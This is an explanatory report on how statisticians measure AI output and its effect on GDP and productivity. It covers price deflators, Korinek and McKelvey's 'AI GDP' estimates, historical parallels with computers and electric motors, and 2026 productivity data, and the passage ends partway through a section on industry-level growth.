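Statisticians convert spending into real output using a deflator, which is a price index for the product. If spending on a product doubles while its price halves, people are buying four times as much of it. The index has to hold quality constant, since otherwise a better product at a higher price would look like inflation. For fast-changing goods such as computers, statisticians use hedonic adjustment, which treats a product as a bundle of characteristics and estimates what each is worth. Conversable Economist's *Is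 GDP Failing to Capture AI* (2026) notes that the official American price index for computers fell by three quarters between 2005 and 2018. This means that a computer with 2005 specifications would have cost a quarter of its 2005 price in 2018. Few buyers would have wanted one by then, so the amount they spent on a computer did not fall by three quarters.

No official price index covers AI specifically. For packaged software, BEA adjusts a general index of software publishers' prices for quality. Since 2023 it has also used cloud computing prices from a private research firm. Highfill and colleagues expect that statisticians would need private data to track AI prices, and that the choice of data could greatly affect measured growth in chips and servers.

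An accurate AI deflator would change real GDP only where the AI goes to a final user, such as a household, a foreign customer or a government office. Suppose the law firm's $50 buys 16 times as much AI as it did a year ago. With the right deflator, the provider's real output rises 16-fold, but so do the law firm's real AI inputs, and the two changes cancel in total real GDP. The provider looks far more productive and the law firm less so.

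A larger error arises when AI replaces a service that people used to provide. A client who paid a lawyer $1,000 for a contract now buys an equally good one from an AI service for $50 and spends the other $950 on things that the freed lawyers produce in new jobs. Real output has risen by $950. Statisticians will record this growth if they treat the two contracts as the same product, because they will then count a 95 percent fall in its price. If they treat the AI contract as a new product, they will record no price fall and no growth, because the client still spends $1,000 in total.

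Something similar happened with mobile phones. Jerry Hausman estimated in 1999 that the US price index for telecommunications had overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because statisticians were slow to include the phones.

### Korinek and McKelvey's estimate of AI output

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure AI output. Anton Korinek did this research as a professor at the University of Virginia and a senior fellow at the Peterson Institute for International Economics, but he also works at the Anthropic Institute, part of an AI developer. Patrick McKelvey works at the Bank of Canada, which published the paper without endorsing it.

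Korinek and McKelvey started from electricity use because AI companies don't publish how much computing they do, and computing rises in proportion to power use for a given mix of chips. They divided projections of data centers' electricity use among types of chip, using Epoch AI's data on how common each type is and how much power it draws, to get the number of hours each type ran. They then multiplied the hours by the lowest contract price for renting that chip to estimate the value of all the computing. By this measure, American spending on AI computing was $37 billion in 2023, $90 billion in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025. Computing power grew faster than spending, roughly tripling each year, because newer chips do more work per dollar.

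They then estimated how much cheaper inference had become at fixed quality, using OpenRouter's price listings for many companies' models. They sorted the models into tiers by benchmark performance, recorded the cheapest price in each tier, and combined the price changes into one index. The price per token fell by about 97 percent a year, or 35-fold. But models' answers to benchmark questions also became about 2.2 times as long each year. Dividing 35 by 2.2 gives about 16, so the price of an answer of given quality fell by about 94 percent a year.

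For training, they used an earlier estimate that the computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two thirds a year. They had almost no data on how computing is split between training and inference, so they assumed half each.

Inference spending rose about 2.4-fold in 2025 and each dollar bought 16 times as much, so quality-adjusted inference output grew about 39-fold. Quality-adjusted training grew about ninefold. The average of the two is 24-fold, or growth of more than 2,000 percent in a year.

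### AI GDP

Korinek and McKelvey also calculate "AI GDP", the value created by AI computing as opposed to human brainpower. They imagine that all data centers and AI laboratories stand on an island that trades with the human economy. The island buys electricity and labor from people, and sells them inference. Its GDP is everything it produces for final use or export, minus what it imports:

*AI GDP = training + sales of AI services − electricity − data center labor − AI services labor*

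Sales of AI services are estimated at 1.5 times the cost of the computing behind them. The total for 2025 is $110 billion + $164 billion − $12 billion − $0.4 billion − $11 billion, or about $251 billion, which is comparable to the revenue of American passenger airlines. New chips don't change the total because they count as both an investment and an import for the island, and the two entries cancel.

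Unlike official GDP, AI GDP counts the law firm's $50 as an export of the island, so the $50 no longer cancels out. AI GDP also includes free use, because Korinek and McKelvey start from computing rather than revenue.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on AI computing | $37 billion | $90 billion | $219 billion |
| Computing, in H100-equivalents | 1.1 million | 3.4 million | 10.7 million |
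| AI GDP at each year's prices | $42 billion | $102 billion | $251 billion |
| AI GDP, quality-adjusted, in 2023 prices | $42 billion | $1.1 trillion | $31 trillion |

The last figure is roughly what the AI output of 2025 would have cost at 2023 prices. It is larger than the whole American economy in 2023, which produced about $28 trillion, but it doesn't mean that AI now does more than everyone else put together, because nobody would have bought anywhere near that much at those prices. The same problem arose, on a far smaller scale, with the firm that bought 100 market reports at $50 and 1,000 at $5.

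Korinek and McKelvey estimate that real GDP growth would have been 2 percentage points higher in 2024 and 4 points higher in 2025 if these quality gains had passed fully into final output. They call this an upper bound. Actual US growth was below 3 percent in both years, so the adjustment would have more than doubled it in 2025.

A rough calculation shows where the 2 points come from. Sales of AI services were about 0.1 percent of GDP in 2023, and their quality-adjusted volume grew 39-fold in 2024. That increase would have added almost 4 points to GDP at 2023 prices but only about 0.2 points at 2024 prices, because by then most of the extra AI cost almost nothing. Korinek and McKelvey use the Fisher index, as BEA does for GDP. It takes the geometric average of the results at old and new prices, which here is about 2 points.

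The bound holds only if buyers benefit from all of the improvement. At the old prices, the AI that the law firm now gets for $50 would have cost $800. The contract would have to improve by roughly the $750 difference, and a client who only wants a standard lease has little use for that improvement.

### How far the estimates depend on their assumptions

The deflator has by far the greatest effect on the result. If the price of inference had fallen by 50 percent a year instead of 94, quality-adjusted inference output would have grown about fivefold in 2025 instead of 39-fold. The 94 percent figure is based on benchmark scores, and Korinek and McKelvey concede that the link between benchmarks and economic usefulness is uncertain. Conversable Economist argues that extra speed and power may be worth a lot to users up to some point and much less after it, so a 2,000 percent increase in output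 needn't increase value by as much. People also use powerful models for simple jobs that an older model would do just as well.

The index follows the cheapest model in each tier, but many customers stay with a more expensive one, so their effective price falls more slowly than the index. The index also understates price declines in another way. A new best model enters only in the month after its release, so the index leaves out the gain from being able to do work that was impossible before.

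A deflator based on human-equivalent hours would be very different. Separate estimates for models from 2025 and 2026 put the price of an hour of AI work near $5, with no sign of a 94 percent fall. If that price was constant, inference output grew only as fast as spending, about 2.4-fold in 2025. The evidence for a constant price is weak, since the estimates cover different tasks and newer models do harder work. But for a person who hires AI by the job, the hourly price is probably more relevant than the cost of matching a two-year-old benchmark score.

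The assumed split between training and inference matters less. If 30 percent of computing went to inference instead of half, combined output would have grown about 18-fold in 2024, and AI GDP for 2025 would be $233 billion. If 70 percent went to inference, output would have grown 30-fold, and AI GDP would be $268 billion. These results assume the split stays the same from year to year. A shift toward inference would make inference grow faster and training slower.

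The spending figures are more reliable, though the electricity data are projections published in 2024. Korinek and McKelvey checked the spending figures against chip sales and found broad agreement after allowing for the sales data being global. The chip-based method shows faster growth, at 291 percent in 2024 and 166 percent in 2025, compared with about 144 percent a year for the United States. Korinek and McKelvey measure spending from AI companies' costs and prices from what customers pay, so they assume that the companies' profit margins stayed stable. If companies cut their margins to win customers, part of the fall in price was a discount and not a gain in efficiency.

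Another weakness of the upper bound on GDP growth is that nobody knows how tokens are divided among uses. Inference for a household is final consumption, inference for a law firm is an intermediate input, and inference that a developer uses to build a new model counts as investment. Korinek and McKelvey can estimate total computing, but not how much of it falls into each category or how firms turn inference into things people buy. A national survey of token use by industry and purpose would help more than a better deflator.

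### The earlier debate about mismeasurement

Economists had a similar argument about the internet. American productivity growth slowed after 2004, as smartphones, search engines and social networks spread, and some suspected that the slowdown was an error in the statistics. Two well-known studies concluded that most of the slowdown was real.

Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf found in 2016 that statisticians understated the fall in computer prices both before and during the slowdown in labor productivity. The error mattered more in the earlier years, when more of the hardware was made in America, so correcting it makes the slowdown larger. They also pointed out that much of the benefit of free online services is a gain in people's leisure, not business output missing from the statistics.

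Syverson (2017) estimated how large the measurement error would have to be to explain the slowdown in US productivity growth. If productivity had kept growing at its earlier pace, the United States would have produced about $3 trillion more a year by then, and even generous estimates of the value of free internet services were far smaller. Productivity growth had also slowed in dozens of countries, and the slowdown was no larger in those that used or produced more digital technology.

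Korinek and McKelvey accept these findings and do not claim that errors in measuring AI noticeably distort headline GDP today, but their argument is about the future. Better chips and free websites helped people do things, so people's time limited the gains. AI may remove that limit by replacing the labor itself. It would then be priced against wages instead of against last year's AI. As AI prices stop collapsing, growth in AI capacity would show up more directly in GDP.

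So far AI mostly resembles the internet, though this is a reasonable account of how it might differ. People still check AI's work, meet clients and carry out experiments, and they are the bottleneck in most firms that researchers have studied. The mismeasurement would grow if AI services began to replace whole purchases from people, as in the example of the client with the $50 contract. Statisticians could look for this in trades such as translation, where demand for human freelancers has already fallen. They could compare what customers used to pay a person with what they pay now for the same text.

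### Digital labor as a factor of production

Some researchers want to change the categories as well as the prices. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (Farach, Cambon and Spataro, 2025) proposes that economists count "digital labor", the autonomous cognitive work of AI, as a third factor of production beside capital and human labor. It argues that AI's effects now end up in total factor productivity (TFP), so nobody can tell whether output rose because of AI or because of better management. Spataro is an executive at Microsoft, which sells AI to businesses.

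Farach and colleagues give several reasons why AI fits neither existing category. A trained model can serve many users at once, as software can. Unlike a machine, it can improve with use, and it may become obsolete almost overnight when a better one appears. It replaces people in some tasks and makes them more productive in others. The researchers compare their proposal to human capital. Economists at first resisted treating education and skills as capital, but by 1992 human capital was part of a standard growth model.

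The main difficulty in counting AI inference as labor is choosing a unit. Statisticians adjust hours worked for skill using wages, so an hour paid at twice the wage counts as twice as much labor. An AI model has no wage, and its price per token depends on competition among providers. The possible conversions from tokens to workers differ by more than a factor of 100.

That choice has a large effect in growth accounting, where an input's contribution to growth is its share of costs multiplied by the logarithmic growth in its quantity. On Korinek and McKelvey's figures, AI services averaged about 0.4 percent of GDP over 2024 and 2025. Digital labor therefore contributed about 0.3 percentage points to growth in 2025 if its quantity grew 2.4-fold, in line with spending, and about 1.4 points if it grew 39-fold. Output is the same in both cases, so TFP growth would be more than a point lower under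 the larger estimate. The official estimate of US TFP growth for that year was only 0.8 points.

Counting AI as labor would also change what productivity means. Suppose a contract that used to take the law firm ten hours of human work now takes eight, plus two human-equivalent hours of AI work. Output per human hour has risen by 25 percent, while output per hour of all labor, human and AI, has not changed. Both measures are useful, but output per human hour better indicates how well off people could be.

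Farach and colleagues also overstate how freely AI scales when they argue that an AI agent can handle a thousand queries as easily as one. Copying a model costs almost nothing, but every answer uses chip time and electricity, which is why American spending on AI computing reached $219 billion. The national accounts already include chips as capital. Economists who added AI as a separate factor of production would need to remove part of that capital to avoid counting the same chips twice.

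### Satellite accounts and new statistics

A less radical option is a satellite account, a supplement that measures one activity across many industries without changing official GDP. BEA has made them for the marine economy (1.8 percent of GDP in 2022) and the digital economy (10 percent).

The agency builds these accounts from detailed tables of what each industry makes and buys. The tables distinguish three types of powered circular saw blade for woodworking but have no product category for AI. Statisticians would have to define AI, find every category that contains some of it, and estimate the AI share of each from company reports, private market research or surveys. BEA economists Highfill, Wasshausen and Prunchak warn in *Measuring AI's direct contribution to US GDP* (2026) that new government data would take many years to collect. Korinek and McKelvey worry that this is too slow, since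 governments that depend on taxing wages need to know early if AI begins to replace workers. Statisticians took decades to start counting R&D as investment after it was first proposed.

Arora (2026), director of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, announced in June that the agency would publish experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy by the end of the year, covering activities such as data center construction, algorithm development and energy use. In September, Britain's Office for National Statistics set out its plan for a similar account in *Measuring artificial intelligence in the UK economy using a thematic account*, which lists the product categories that contain AI and names several unsolved problems, including how to decide which country owns and produces an AI service.

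The System of National Accounts, the international manual that most countries follow, did not mention AI in its 2008 edition. The 2025 edition gives AI its own line within computer software, so countries that adopt it will report AI investment separately. Data that firms collect for their own use also count as an asset in the new edition. BEA has tested the data change for the United States, and José Bayoán Santiago Calderón's *Toward Economics Statistics On* estimates that it would have raised average annual growth from 2002 to 2024 by 0.07 percentage points.

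All these accounts describe the production of AI, which is easier to measure than its use. An account of production would record the provider's $50, but not whether the lawyers wrote a better contract or finished early. Measuring use depends on surveys, and *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* (Highfill and Samuels, 2026) shows that the current ones are unreliable. The share of American firms that told the Census Bureau they didn't know whether they used AI rose from 6.7 percent in the 2016–2018 survey to 24.6 percent in the 2020–2022 survey.

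One study compared industries that use AI heavily with the rest and estimated that total factor productivity in the heavy users grew about 2 percentage points a year faster after 2021 than earlier trends implied. When it identified heavy users by their survey answers for 2018 instead of 2022, the estimate fell to 0.9 points and was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The study recommends finer industry detail and survey questions that stay the same from year to year.

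Brookings' *Counting AI* proposes an index of how intensively each industry and region uses generative AI, combining government surveys with usage data from AI providers. It also proposes tracking how households spend their time, which would help account for free chatbots, since they generate no payments to count. Providers already know roughly how many tokens each business customer buys. If statistical agencies could match those records to the customers' sales, prices and hours worked, they could see whether firms that use more AI produce more, without relying on executives' estimates.

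## Why computers took decades to show in productivity statistics

Economists argued about whether statisticians were missing the effects of computers long before anyone asked the same about AI. In 1987 Robert Solow, an MIT economist who won the Nobel Prize later that year, wrote in a book review, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Economists came to call this puzzle Solow's paradox.

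Output per hour in the US private nonfarm business sector grew by about 3.1 percent a year between 1950 and 1972, 1.3 percent between 1972 and 1988, and 0.8 percent between 1988 and 1996, according to the economic historian Paul David's *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (2000). Meanwhile, computers' share of real equipment investment rose from almost nothing in 1975 to 27 percent in 1996, according to *Computers Can Accelerate Productivity Growth* in Issues in Science and Technology. The Kansas City Fed's *Has the Surge in Computer Spending Fundamentally Changed the Economy?* (1998) found that the computer sector grew ten times as fast as the whole economy between 1982 and 1996.

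*The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s*, by the Federal Reserve economists Oliner and Sichel (2000), estimates that output per hour grew by almost 2.7 percent a year in the late 1990s, up from 1.6 percent earlier in the decade. The faster growth lasted until about 2004. Productivity growth then slowed in 27 of 32 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, according to the economist Chad Syverson's lecture *The Productivity J-Curve* (2022).

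A full explanation would have to cover the slump in productivity growth that began in the 1970s, the recovery around 1995 and the second slump after 2004, but none of the usual explanations covers all three.

### A small share of the economy's capital

In *Computers and Output Growth Revisited* (1994), Oliner and Sichel addressed the complaint that companies had spent billions on computers with little to show for it. They thought there had never been much of a puzzle. They used growth accounting, which estimates an input's contribution to output growth by multiplying its share of income by its growth rate. In the early 1990s the stock of computer hardware grew by about 17 percent a year, but computers earned only 1.4 percent of business income. Their contribution was therefore about a quarter of a percentage point a year, which is easy to overlook.

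Nobody can observe the income that computers earn, so Oliner and Sichel estimated it from what a computer must earn to be worth buying. In 1997 a personal computer had to earn 68 cents a year for every dollar it was worth, made up of 4 cents for a normal return, about 30 cents for depreciation and 34 cents for the fall in computer prices. Computers' share of total income was still small, because businesses owned far more of other kinds of capital.

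By the late 1990s the stock of computer hardware was larger and growing faster, and it contributed about 0.6 percentage points a year to growth. Hardware, software and communication equipment together contributed 1.1 points, up from about half a point before.

This explains well why computers did little for growth before 1995, but Oliner and Sichel acknowledge that it doesn't explain why growth in everything else collapsed. By David's figures, total factor productivity (TFP) grew by about 1.4 percent a year from 1929 to 1966 and by 0.04 percent from 1966 to 1989. Growth accounting also assumes that computers earn the same net return as any other investment, so it can't show whether firms were wasting money on them or earning unusually high returns.

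By the same arithmetic, AI services added about 0.3 percentage points to American growth in 2025 if their quantity grew in line with spending. That is slightly more than computer hardware added in the early 1990s, but annual productivity growth often changes by more than 0.3 points for unrelated reasons.

### Makers and users of computers

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, accepted that productivity growth had recovered but attributed the recovery to the manufacture of computers rather than their use. In his calculation, which Oliner and Sichel reproduce, computer makers produced 0.9 percent of business output before 1995 and their output per hour grew by 25.1 percent a year, which added about 0.2 percentage points to annual growth in business productivity. After 1995, they produced 1.5 percent of output and their output per hour grew by 35.1 percent a year, which added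 about 0.5 percentage points.

Computer manufacturing therefore accounts for 0.3 points of the acceleration. Gordon first thought this was all that remained after he removed the effects of the economic boom and of changes in how statisticians measure prices. With revised data, he put the remaining acceleration at 0.5 points, which left 0.2 for everything else.

Oliner and Sichel agreed with Gordon about the computer makers but not about the boom. They tried to explain the whole acceleration of about one percentage point, attributing almost half a point to the use of information technology and another quarter point to making computers and their chips. The dispute was therefore over how much of the late-1990s growth was temporary, which nobody could know in 2000. Productivity kept growing quickly until about 2004, about three years after demand for computers slumped, which counts against the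 view that the makers alone explained the acceleration.

Efficiency gains in making data center equipment would add less to US productivity during an American AI boom, because gains in making imported equipment raise productivity mainly in other countries.

### Mismeasured output

If statisticians overstate inflation, they understate real output, so a measured slump in productivity may not be real. David tested this with a generous correction. A commission that reviewed the American consumer price index in the 1990s had concluded that the index overstated rises in the cost of living by 1.1 percentage points a year. Adding all of that to TFP growth for 1966 to 1989 raises it from 0.04 to 1.14 percent, still below the earlier 1.4 percent. The correction also makes sense only if the error began in 1966, for which there is no evidence. An error of the same size in both periods would not change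 the size of the slowdown.

In another version, the slowdown comes from the growth of industries whose output is hard to measure, such as finance, trade and construction. Their share of private output rose from about 50 percent in 1947–1969 to 60 percent in 1969–1990. David reports that this shift lowered recorded growth in output per hour by only 0.13 percentage points a year, less than 12 percent of the slowdown.

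David was more interested in the delay in adding new products to price indexes, which also affected mobile phones. By the time statisticians add a product, its steepest price falls are usually over. The error grows if new products arrive faster, and computers helped companies design and launch them faster. Using data on American supermarkets, David calculated that new products may have risen from about 9 percent of the stock on the shelves to 46 percent between 1975 and 1992. But many were slight variations on old ones, and he had no estimate of how much growth the delay had hidden.

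The accounts also treated most business software as a running expense until a revision in October 1999, much as they treat purchased inference now. Companies were building up a large stock of software that did not count as output when they bought it.

### Factories built around a shaft

David's best-known explanation, which he first gave in 1990, is a comparison with electricity. For most of the nineteenth century, a single water wheel or steam engine powered a factory's machines. It turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor, and belts connected the shafts to the machines. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes the drawbacks. The machines had to stand in rows alongside the shafts. The whole network turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the entire factory.

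The first factories with electric motors, in the 1880s, used them only to turn the existing shafts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms through the old shafts and belts. Later, engineers divided the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Eventually they gave every machine its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive. Factories could then place machines in whatever order suited the work.

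Electric motors supplied less than half a percent of the power in American factories at the end of the 1880s and about 11 percent in 1904. Their share passed half only around 1920 and reached 78 percent in 1929. Output per hour in manufacturing rose by 12 percent between 1909 and 1919, and by 72 percent over the next ten years.

David found that the productivity surge of the 1920s was strongly associated with the spread of motors that drove individual machines. That doesn't prove the motors caused it, because assembly lines spread in the same years, although cheap, flexible power made them easier to build. Computers' share of the services provided by American business equipment rose from about half a percent in 1979 to about 14 percent in 1990. By David's reckoning, Solow made his remark when computers had spread about as far as electric motors had by 1900, some two decades before the surge.

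David also thought that the personal computer had delayed the gains. In the 1970s, firms had begun to buy machines designed for one job, such as word processors for contracts and insurance forms. The personal computer displaced them because it could do many jobs and new software kept arriving for it. People could make better-looking documents and charts with it, but each person used it separately, and the organization of work changed little. People also lost time learning and relearning the software.

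### What it cost firms to reorganize

The factory owners' experience suggests that firms should gain more from computers if they reorganize around them instead of only buying them, and that the gains should take years. Brynjolfsson and Hitt (2003), in *Computing Productivity*, tested this with data on 527 large American firms from 1987 to 1994. They compared changes in each firm's computers with changes in its productivity, over one year and over longer periods.

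Over one year, firms' productivity gains from computers were about what any ordinary investment would bring. Over five to seven years, they were up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt took this as a sign that firms were also making other changes, which were slow and expensive but eventually paid off. Some of the difference may arise because records of how much a firm's computers changed in a single year contain a lot of error, which makes the one-year effect look smaller than it is.

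In earlier work, summarized in AcaWiki's *Beyond the productivity paradox*, the two economists found that firms with both computers and decentralized work were about 5 percent more productive than firms with neither. Firms that bought computers without changing how people worked could end up worse off than if they had bought none. Well-managed firms may be better at both using computers and decentralizing work, so 5 percent probably overstates what a badly managed firm would gain by copying them.

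### The productivity J-curve

Reorganization also distorts the statistics. Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each produce $100,000 a year. For one year, 10 of them leave their normal jobs to redesign how orders move through the firm and retrain their colleagues. Sales fall from $10 million to $9 million, so output per worker falls by 10 percent. But those 10 workers spent the year building an asset, a better way of working, which cost the firm $1 million in lost sales and is not recorded in any account.

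The next year they return to their jobs, and the better organization brings in an extra $200,000 a year.

| | Before | Year of reorganizing | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | $10.0 million | $9.0 million | $10.2 million |
| Unrecorded investment | none | $1.0 million | none |
| Recorded output per worker | $100,000 | $90,000 | $102,000 |
| Growth, as recorded | | −10% | +13% |
| Growth, counting the investment | | 0% | +2% |

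The slump and most of the jump that follows are measurement errors. Even the 2 percent is a return on an asset that the firm paid for, so an accurate measure of TFP would not have moved. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, named the pattern after the shape of the error, which dips before it rises.

In a whole economy, firms reorganize at different times. The error then depends on whether hidden investment is speeding up:

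*true TFP growth − recorded TFP growth = hidden investment as a share of output × (growth of that investment − growth of the stock it builds)*

If hidden investment is 5 percent of output and grows by 12 percent a year while the stock of hidden capital grows by 6 percent, statisticians understate TFP growth by 0.3 points a year. Once the investment grows more slowly than the stock, they overstate TFP growth. The error disappears when the two grow at the same rate, however large the investment. This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues found almost no distortion from research and development, on which American companies have spent steadily for decades.

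Brynjolfsson and colleagues used stock market values to estimate investments that no account records. If two firms differ only in that one owns an extra dollar of computers, and investors value that firm $12 higher, the other $11 presumably reflects reorganization, training and whatever else came with the computers. An earlier study had found almost exactly $12, with a margin of error from about $4 to $20. In their draft, Brynjolfsson and colleagues assumed $10 for both software and hardware. At $5, the correction would be less than half as large.

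Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021) estimated that by the end of 2017 American total factor productivity (TFP) was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure. Most of the gap came from software. If they are right, the national accounts omitted trillions of dollars' worth of improvements in how American businesses were organized.

Their estimates do less to explain Solow's paradox itself. The gap between true and recorded TFP becomes noticeable only in the 1990s, after Solow's remark, so hidden investment in computers can't explain the slump of the 1970s and 1980s. It doesn't explain the slump after 2004 either. Recorded TFP growth fell from 1.63 percent a year in 1995–2004 to 0.40 percent in 2005–2017, a drop of 1.2 points. In a revised version of the working paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004, so it widened by only about 0.3 points a year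 after that. In the first draft, correcting for hidden investment made the slowdown larger, because hidden investment had grown even faster during the boom.

Software had also not reached the rising part of the J by 2017, because companies were still increasing their spending on it. Hardware had reached it slightly, because spending on it had slowed. As a result, recorded growth for 2016 was about 0.2 percentage points too high, according to the first draft.

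The hidden spending may also not be investment at all. Michael Kiley, another Federal Reserve economist, assumed that installing computers disrupts a firm, and calculated that their contribution to growth had been negative since the mid-1970s. Oliner and Sichel replied that this implied the cost of training, support and maintenance would fall sharply once the buying boom ended, whereas old computer systems still need a great deal of attention. Spending that a firm must repeat every year is a running cost and brings no later jump in productivity. High share prices may also reflect good managers or weak competition, neither of which requires a firm to reorganize.

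### How well the comparison fits AI

AI most resembles earlier technologies in the need to reorganize work around it. *The AI Moment?* (Daly 2026), a speech by the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco, gives the example of lenders that use AI to read loan documents and check finished applications. This saves time and money but leaves the rest of the process unchanged, as when factories used a new electric motor to turn an old line shaft. Some of the companies Anthropic interviewed shelved working systems because nothing around those systems had changed. American factories that adopted AI lost productivity at first, as the J-curve predicts.

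David's criticism of the personal computer applies almost unchanged to chatbots. A chatbot is a general-purpose tool that each employee uses separately, mostly to write, and a firm can introduce it without changing anyone's job.

The boom of the 1990s was one of the best periods for productivity since the 1960s, but the data at the time were no clearer than today's. Daly, who joined the San Francisco Fed in those years, recalls that the figures published in 1995 and 1996 showed no acceleration, although later revisions showed that it had begun before 1995. In October 1997, the newsletter Left Business Observer was still skeptical in *Where's the payoff?*, even though the government had just revised growth in output per hour for the spring quarter from 0.7 percent to 2.7 percent. A statistical model that uses only data up to 1997 can't confirm the boom either, according to the San Francisco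 Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026).

Some people expect AI to raise productivity sooner than computers did because it is spreading faster. One American worker in four used a computer in 1987 and one in two about a decade later, according to The New York Review of Books. Generative AI went from almost no users at work to 39 percent of employed adults in less than four years. Most of them already had a computer and an internet connection, so they needed no new equipment.

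David faced a similar objection in 2000, when critics said that computers were spreading much faster than electricity had. He answered that the better comparison was with the motors that drove individual machines, which mattered most for productivity. Electric power as a whole did spread more slowly than computers, but these motors grew by 26 percent a year relative to total factory power between 1899 and 1914. The share of equipment services that came from computers grew at the same rate between 1979 and 1997. The match is this close partly because of the years and measures he chose, but he was right that a technology can be in every building and still be used for little of the work. Generative AI has many users but is used in only about 6 percent of working hours.

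A deeper difference, which Korinek and McKelvey also stress, is that AI may replace labor instead of assisting it. A client who buys a finished contract from an AI service does not need to reorganize, so the gain could come without the long delay. Most firms that researchers have studied do not yet use AI this way.

AI might also do part of the reorganizing. Agents can write the software that connects a firm's systems, draft new procedures and answer employees' questions about them. If AI halved the work in the example above, the firm would need 5 people for the year instead of 10, and its recorded output would dip by 5 percent. Electric motors could not help redesign factories in this way. But software can't remove every obstacle, and staff resistance stopped some of the projects in Anthropic's interviews. AI is also changing every few months, so a firm that reorganizes around this year's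 models may have to reorganize again for next year's. Daly suspects that some firms are so busy learning the newest tools that they have not begun to rethink their business.

Even if the comparison between AI and electric motors holds, it doesn't establish when productivity would surge. American factories first used electric motors in 1883, and productivity surged almost 40 years later. Daly dates the origins of AI to the 1940s and 1950s, so with the same lag the surge would be well overdue. Counting from ChatGPT's release in 2022 puts it around 2060. Almost any path of productivity fits a forecast that can start from either date.

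The choice of technologies also biases the comparison. Economists study the dynamo and the computer because both eventually succeeded. David himself warned that a payoff is never assured, and that a society can spend heavily on technologies that prove uneconomic and later abandon them. In the 1950s, promoters of atomic energy promised electricity too cheap to meter, but seventy years later no country has it. The dedicated word processor sold well in the 1970s but had almost vanished within about a decade, and its buyers lost what they had spent on arranging their offices around it. In their early years, such technologies can look much like successful ones, with heavy spending, enthusiastic users and no visible effect on national productivity, so a lag is not evidence that a boom is coming.

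Repeating Brynjolfsson and Hitt's test on firms that use AI would give better evidence. If AI resembles the computer, a firm's productivity gains over five to seven years should be several times its gains over one year. The first firms adopted generative AI in 2023, so nobody can run the full test before about 2028. If the long-run gains turn out no larger than the short-run ones, larger gains are unlikely to appear later.

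## What productivity statistics show for AI so far

Output per hour in US nonfarm businesses rose 2.4 percent in the year to the third quarter of 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' first estimate, in *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was lower. The Bureau raised it in December after GDP growth for the quarter turned out to be 4.3 percent at an annual rate instead of 3.4, Reuters reported. Both estimates are high compared with the 2010s but ordinary over the longer record.

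| Period | Growth in output per hour, percent a year |
|---|---|
| 1947 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1 |
| End of 2019 to early 2024 | about 2.0 |
| Early 2024 to mid-2026 | about 2.3 |
| Year to the third quarter of 2026 | 2.4 |

The long averages come from the August release of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). The split at early 2024 is based on an index in the same release that also covers farms, but including them makes very little difference.

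Total factor productivity (TFP) grew 0.8 percent in 2025, about twice its average pace from 2005 to 2017 and half its pace in the computer boom of 1995 to 2004.

### Growth before and after generative AI

Carollo and colleagues at the Federal Reserve Board concluded that the pickup in productivity growth mostly predates generative AI, and the table supports them. Growth had already risen from 1.5 percent a year to about 2.0 percent in the period that ended in early 2024. In September 2023, only 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau they used AI. Growth then rose by another 0.3 percentage points, the most AI could have added unless growth would otherwise have slowed.

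But that split changes a lot with very little new data. Carollo and colleagues did most of their analysis in June. Including the revised second quarter of 2026 and the strong third quarter raises growth since early 2024 to about 2.6 percent, which doubles the later gain to 0.6 points.

The starting date also affects the average growth rate. Batten, in *U.S. Productivity Jumped in Q3; Unit Labor Costs Fell*, dated the acceleration to the beginning of 2023, just after ChatGPT's release. Productivity growth had averaged 2.7 percent a year since then, according to the data available for the third quarter of 2025. But any period that starts when growth picks up will show fast growth, whatever the cause.

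### High-growth and low-growth periods

In May 2026, San Francisco Fed economists used a regime-switching model to examine whether the economy had entered a lasting period of fast productivity growth. The model assumes that the underlying growth rate is either high or low and stays that way for years before switching. Random variation hides the underlying rate, so the model estimates the probability of each rate from how well that rate fits the data.

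At the end of 2025, the probability of a high-growth period was 57 percent based on labor productivity but only 21 percent based on TFP corrected for how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Output had grown about 2.5 percent a year for three years with almost no growth in employment, which raised output per hour. TFP rose less because part of the extra output came from businesses' heavy investment in equipment.

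A simplified version of the model shows how slowly new data change the estimated probability that productivity is in a high-growth period. Suppose the high rate is 3 percent, the low rate is 1.5 percent, and quarterly figures vary around whichever rate applies with a standard deviation of 2 points. Growth of 4.9 percent, as in the third quarter of 2026, is 2.7 times as likely in a high-growth period as in a low-growth one. Growth of 0.8 percent, as in the first quarter, is 1.7 times as likely in a low-growth period, and the second quarter's 2.1 percent is almost equally likely in both. If we ignore the chance of a switch between periods, the three quarters together would raise the probability of a high-growth period from 57 percent to about 66 percent.

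When the San Francisco economists reran their model using only data up to 1997, the probabilities were similarly unclear, although a boom was under way. Both probabilities were rising, and labor productivity gave the more optimistic signal, as it does now. The economists see this as a reason for cautious optimism, but it is weak evidence because the 1990s are a single case and an investment boom that later disappointed could produce the same pattern.

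### Which industries grew

Growth in output per hour averaged 2.5 percent a year from the third quarter of 2022 to the second quarter of 2025, compared with 1.2 percent in the 2010s. If AI caused this pickup, the industries that use AI most should account for much of it. The Kansas City Fed tested this with quarterly productivity data by industry and the Census Bureau's survey of AI use.

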